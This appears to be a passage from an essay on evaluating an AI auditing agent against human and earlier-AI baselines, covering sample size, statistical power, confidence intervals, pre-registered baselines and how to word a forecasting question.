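The formula assumes the files are independent. Miller found that on one reading test with several questions about each passage, accounting for the connection between those questions tripled the standard error. If the same were true of the audit files, 155 of them would be worth about 17 independent ones. The firm should therefore take one file from each of 155 companies instead of 155 files from six.

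Repeated runs can also make a test more precise. In Miller's example of a 198-question test, having both models answer each question ten times reduces the smallest gap the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. Repeating an auditor's work costs more than repeating an agent's, so a comparison might repeat only the agent's. If only one side repeated its answers in Miller's example, the smallest detectable gap would be about 10.8 points.

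### What a single showing can establish

With one file, the formula gives a detectable gain of 124 points, which is more than the largest possible gain of 100. With ten files, it gives 39 points.

The formula is only approximate for such small numbers, but counting coin tosses leads to the same conclusion. If the new agent and the alternative were equally good, each file on which they disagreed would be like the toss of a fair coin. If they disagreed on only one file, the agent would win it by luck half the time. The agent would need five wins and no losses to bring that chance below 5%, since 0.5⁵ is about 3%.

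Even 60 tasks can be far too few. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) calculates that a comparison of this size would detect a true 5-point improvement only about 8% of the time. The calculation assumes the favourable case in which the new method never fails where the old one succeeds, and it uses a two-sided test, which requires six wins instead of the five needed for a one-sided test.

A single success is more informative when existing methods almost never succeed, as with a famous open conjecture. But auditors find errors in accounts all the time, so one impressive audit by an agent is almost no evidence that it is better than they are.

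### Running the test and reporting the result

Every option now works on the same 155 files. A different person handles a file each time it comes up, because someone who had already seen it might remember the error. The firm assigns people to files at random, and people and agents fill in the same template so that the graders can't easily tell whose work they are marking. Crashes, refusals and late reports count as failures. The firm also records every setting it tried, including the ones it discarded.

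The new agent succeeds on 78% of the files. The table assumes a standard deviation of 0.5 for every comparison.

| Alternative | Trial score (60 files) | Final score (155 files) | New agent's lead, in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff auditors with last year's agent | 78% | 73% | 5 | −3 to 13 |
| Last year's agent alone | 68% | 67% | 11 | 3 to 19 |
| Senior auditors with current software | 67% | 65% | 13 | 5 to 21 |
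| Staff auditors with current software | 60% | 61% | 17 | 9 to 25 |

The developer's claim is true of this firm's senior auditors, at least on these files and at this price. But the firm could get most of the benefit by giving last year's agent to its staff. The new agent's lead over that workflow could easily be due to chance, although a gain of 10 points is also consistent with the data.

The main baseline scored 78% in the trial and 73% in the final test. If the firm had compared the new agent with the baseline's trial score, it would have concluded that the agent added nothing.

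The firm shouldn't buy the agent on this evidence. It could test more files, but it should decide how many in advance, because anyone who adds files until the result looks good will sometimes be fooled by luck. It could also test staff auditors working with the new agent, and apply the two-baseline test to see whether the staff still add anything.

The developer may be tempted to announce whichever of the four comparisons went best. Each one is another chance of a lucky win, so the developer should divide the 5% false-positive rate by four before claiming a win over any of them. Detecting a 10-point gain would then take about 240 files. The firm doesn't need this correction because it named its main baseline beforehand.

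### Which baseline suits which decision?

| Decision | Baseline | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Buying a tool | The best option the buyer could get now for the same total cost | The buyer's own outcome |
| Replacing a workflow | The current workflow, and the current staff using the new tool | Quality, total cost and serious mistakes over several months |
| Funding research | The best existing method after equal tuning, and earlier versions of the new one | Rate of improvement, and results at several budgets |
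| Forecasting | A named option, frozen at a stated date | Scores on a fixed set of tasks, including those of earlier systems |
| Setting a safety threshold | Tools from a named year, and tools that nobody can now withdraw | How much more harm someone could do with the new system |

The same audit results can support different conclusions for different people. The firm has no good reason to buy yet. A research funder might be encouraged that the agent alone improved by 11 points in a year. A forecaster would want at least one earlier score before extrapolating. A safety team with a similar result for a dangerous skill might act as a precaution before the gain was certain.

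### Objections to the procedure

The best experts are often scarce, so many people's real alternative is ordinary care or no care at all. The strongest practical baseline already allows for this, as with the shop owner who can't afford a lawyer. Suppose a small charity also can't afford an expert, and a volunteer with a checklist would find 20% of the serious errors in its accounts, while the new agent would find 60%.

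But people without access to experts may have other options. If the volunteer could find 50% of the errors with a free older model, the new agent's gain is 10 points instead of 40. The developer should also say that its agent is better than a volunteer, not professionals. When the alternative is no check at all, evaluators still need to measure harm, since an agent that misses 40% of serious errors could give the charity's trustees false confidence.

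Another objection is that early technologies would fail the test and people would abandon them too soon. This would be a serious problem if funders used the buyer's test, because they would have rejected the early systems on FrontierMath Tier 4. A funder should therefore look at how fast a method is improving and what might limit it.

The objection is still partly right. Developers learn from customers and need their money, so a technology might never become good if every buyer waited until it was. A firm could reasonably pay for a small pilot of an agent that is still worse than the baseline. It should treat the cost as an investment, with a spending limit and a date for testing again, because many early technologies never catch up, though people tend to remember the ones that did.

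Naming and dating the baseline in advance prevents critics from repeatedly demanding a stronger one, which developers may complain about. Without an agreed baseline, once an agent beats staff auditors, critics can ask about senior auditors, and then about senior auditors with last year's agent. If both sides agree to use the best workflow available in January 2027, a critic can't reject the result because something better came out in June. A comparison with the newer workflow would test a new claim without invalidating the old result.

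The agreement also stops the developer from switching to an easier baseline after seeing the results. For trials of people using AI, Kelly and colleagues recommend that an independent party check that the researchers registered a complete plan before collecting any data. A firm buying software in 2028 would still need a new test, even if everyone accepted the old one.

### A model forecasting question

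A forecasting question is better if it specifies the baseline, the budget, the outcome and the date. If the question is only whether AI will "outperform auditors by 2028", forecasters might disagree about the answer even after seeing all the evidence.

It also has to say what happens if nobody runs the test. Suppose a forecaster thinks the agent has a 60% chance of passing, but that there is only a 25% chance of anyone testing it. If the question resolved to "no" without a test, her forecast would be 15%, and readers might think she doubted the agent. The version below avoids this problem:

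> Will an AI agent working alone on audit files have a success rate at least 10 percentage points higher than staff auditors using the best AI agent on general sale on 1 January 2027? The evaluator must be independent of the developer and must choose the staff auditors' agent using separate trial files. The agent working alone and the auditors with their agent each get the same client records, $400 and two working days per file. Success means reporting the planted error and nothing false, or reporting no error in a clean file. The evaluator must use at least 155 files from different companies, hide the source of each report from the graders and count every attempt. The first such test published by 31 December 2027 decides the answer. If there is none, the question is void.
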